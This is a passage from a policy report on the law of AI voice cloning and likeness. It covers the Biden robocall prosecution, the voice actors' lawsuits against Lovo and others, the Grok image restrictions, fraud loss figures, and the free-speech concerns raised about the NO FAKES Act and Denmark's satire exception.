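In the best-known American case, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a robocall in Joe Biden's cloned voice two days before the state's presidential primary in January 2024. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording.

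The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. The fine was for disguising the number the calls came from, because he sent them before the FCC ruled on AI voices. If he doesn't pay, the Justice Department has to sue him for the money. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more carefully.

New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate. He admitted arranging the calls but said he wanted to warn the country about AI. His lawyers argued that the primary was not a real one because the national Democratic Party hadn't approved it. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22 charges.

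The acquittal is a poor guide to how a fraud trial would go, because Kramer took nobody's money and the charges depended on election law. But the case suggests that the authorities find it easier to act against companies that carry a fake than against those that supply the tool used to make it. The magician said he had used ElevenLabs' software, but ElevenLabs received neither of the federal penalties.

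### Lawsuits over copied voices and names

People whose voices or names have commercial value have brought most of the lawsuits. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued the voice-cloning company Lovo in 2024. They said that people working for Lovo had hired them anonymously through the freelance site Fiverr, supposedly for research or test scripts, and that the company then sold clones of their voices under other names. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. But the judge let them continue with their claims for breach of contract and their claims under New York's likeness and consumer protection laws. A developer may therefore be liable for a clone even under laws that don't mention AI.

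Two audiobook narrators who made similar accusations against ElevenLabs settled, so there is no ruling for others to rely on. David Greene, a former radio host, sued Google in January 2026 over an AI podcast voice that he says imitates his. Google says it used a paid actor. Copying a voice can be hard to prove when nobody uses the person's name, because two people can sound alike.

Using a person's name without imitating their voice can also lead to a lawsuit. In March 2026 the journalist Julia Angwin sued the company behind Grammarly, a writing assistant, over a feature that presented AI-generated advice under the names of real writers and scholars without their consent. The company withdrew the feature after widespread complaints.

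In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ordered a media company and a software company to pay a voice actress 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) over a clone of her voice. She had recorded audiobooks for the media company, which gave the recordings to the software company, and the software company turned them into a text-to-speech product. The court held that owning the recordings did not entitle the media company to let others clone her voice.

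All these claimants are people who were themselves duplicated, and they could identify the companies they sued. Victims of a fraudulent call rarely know which company's service was used. No published judgment seems to have ordered a voice-cloning service to repay someone defrauded by one of its customers.

Regulators have also mostly left voice-cloning services alone. The FTC said in April 2025 that it had brought five cases under its impersonation rule in the rule's first year. In the first case, it accused a student-debt business of pretending to be affiliated with the US Department of Education, an alleged deception that required no AI. No agency seems to have filed a case in response to the Consumer Federation of America's draft complaint against Speechify.

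### Whether the rules have changed products or losses

The clearest case of legal pressure changing a product concerns sexual images. Users had made many sexualised pictures of real people with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026, regulators in several countries opened investigations, and California's Attorney General demanded that the company stop. The social network X, which xAI owns, announced that it would prevent Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that it would block users from generating such pictures where they are illegal. The second limit suggests that the law influenced the design, although public anger and temporary bans on Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia may have mattered just as much.

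There is no comparable evidence for voice cloning. The ELVIS Act had been in force for eight months when Consumer Reports found that most of the services it tested required no real proof of consent. Descript was stricter under the same laws, so the companies' own choices probably explain the difference. Speechify later added a check, but nobody has shown that a law prompted it.

No study seems to have measured whether any of these rules reduced fraud losses. Americans reported losing about $2.7 billion to impostor scams in 2023 and $2.95 billion in 2024, the year the FTC's rule took effect. The increase doesn't prove that the rule failed, because it applied for only nine months of 2024 and losses might have risen faster without it. Most of these scams also probably didn't involve a cloned voice. Article 50 is too new to have an enforcement record, and no fine under it appears to be public.

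Frontier Economics could estimate the effect of the British refund scheme because banks record each payment and regulators had figures from before the scheme began. Regulators could collect similar evidence on cloning by requiring services to report how many unauthorised clones they block, how many complaints they receive and how many accounts they close.

### Foreign thieves, small developers and lawful speech

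Many thieves, such as the scam gangs in Myanmar, work in countries where American or European police can't easily arrest them. Longer prison sentences are unlikely to deter a gang that doesn't expect a trial.

Rules for companies are more likely to work across borders. The EU AI Act applies to providers that sell in the EU wherever they are based, and a company with European customers could lose sales there if it doesn't comply. This is a good argument for placing some duties on developers as well as thieves, but the argument doesn't apply to an anonymous programmer who publishes a voice cloner and has no customers or assets in Europe.

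Small developers may struggle to pay for lawyers, identity checks and staff to review complaints. The EU has partly addressed this by lowering its maximum fines for small companies, and California by exempting systems with fewer users from its labelling law. But a thief can choose an exempt service, and a small company can clone a voice as convincingly as a large one. Duties based on a feature's danger would avoid this problem. A small service that offers only preset voices needs few checks, while one that clones any recording should ask for proof of consent. Descript offered such a check in a free product, so the cost can't be prohibitive for every small company.

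Laws that make platforms remove imitations also threaten lawful speech, because a platform risks a penalty for leaving a replica online but usually not for deleting a parody. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, says the NO FAKES Act would create a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove too much. NetChoice has an interest in opposing the bill, since its members would have to pay for compliance, but its point about incentives is still correct. The American Civil Liberties Union also opposes the bill, and critics warn of a "heckler's veto", in which anyone who dislikes a video can have it removed by complaining. Senators have indicated they may revise the bill to protect free speech.

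Denmark has tried to solve the problem with an exception for satire, parody and social criticism. The exception doesn't apply if an imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026). Justitia, a Danish think tank, objected that Danish law does not clearly define misinformation, and a member of the Danish parliament raised this concern with the minister. Stampe accepts that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it. But a court may take months to rule, while a platform has to decide quickly and may delete a satirical video rather than risk a fine.
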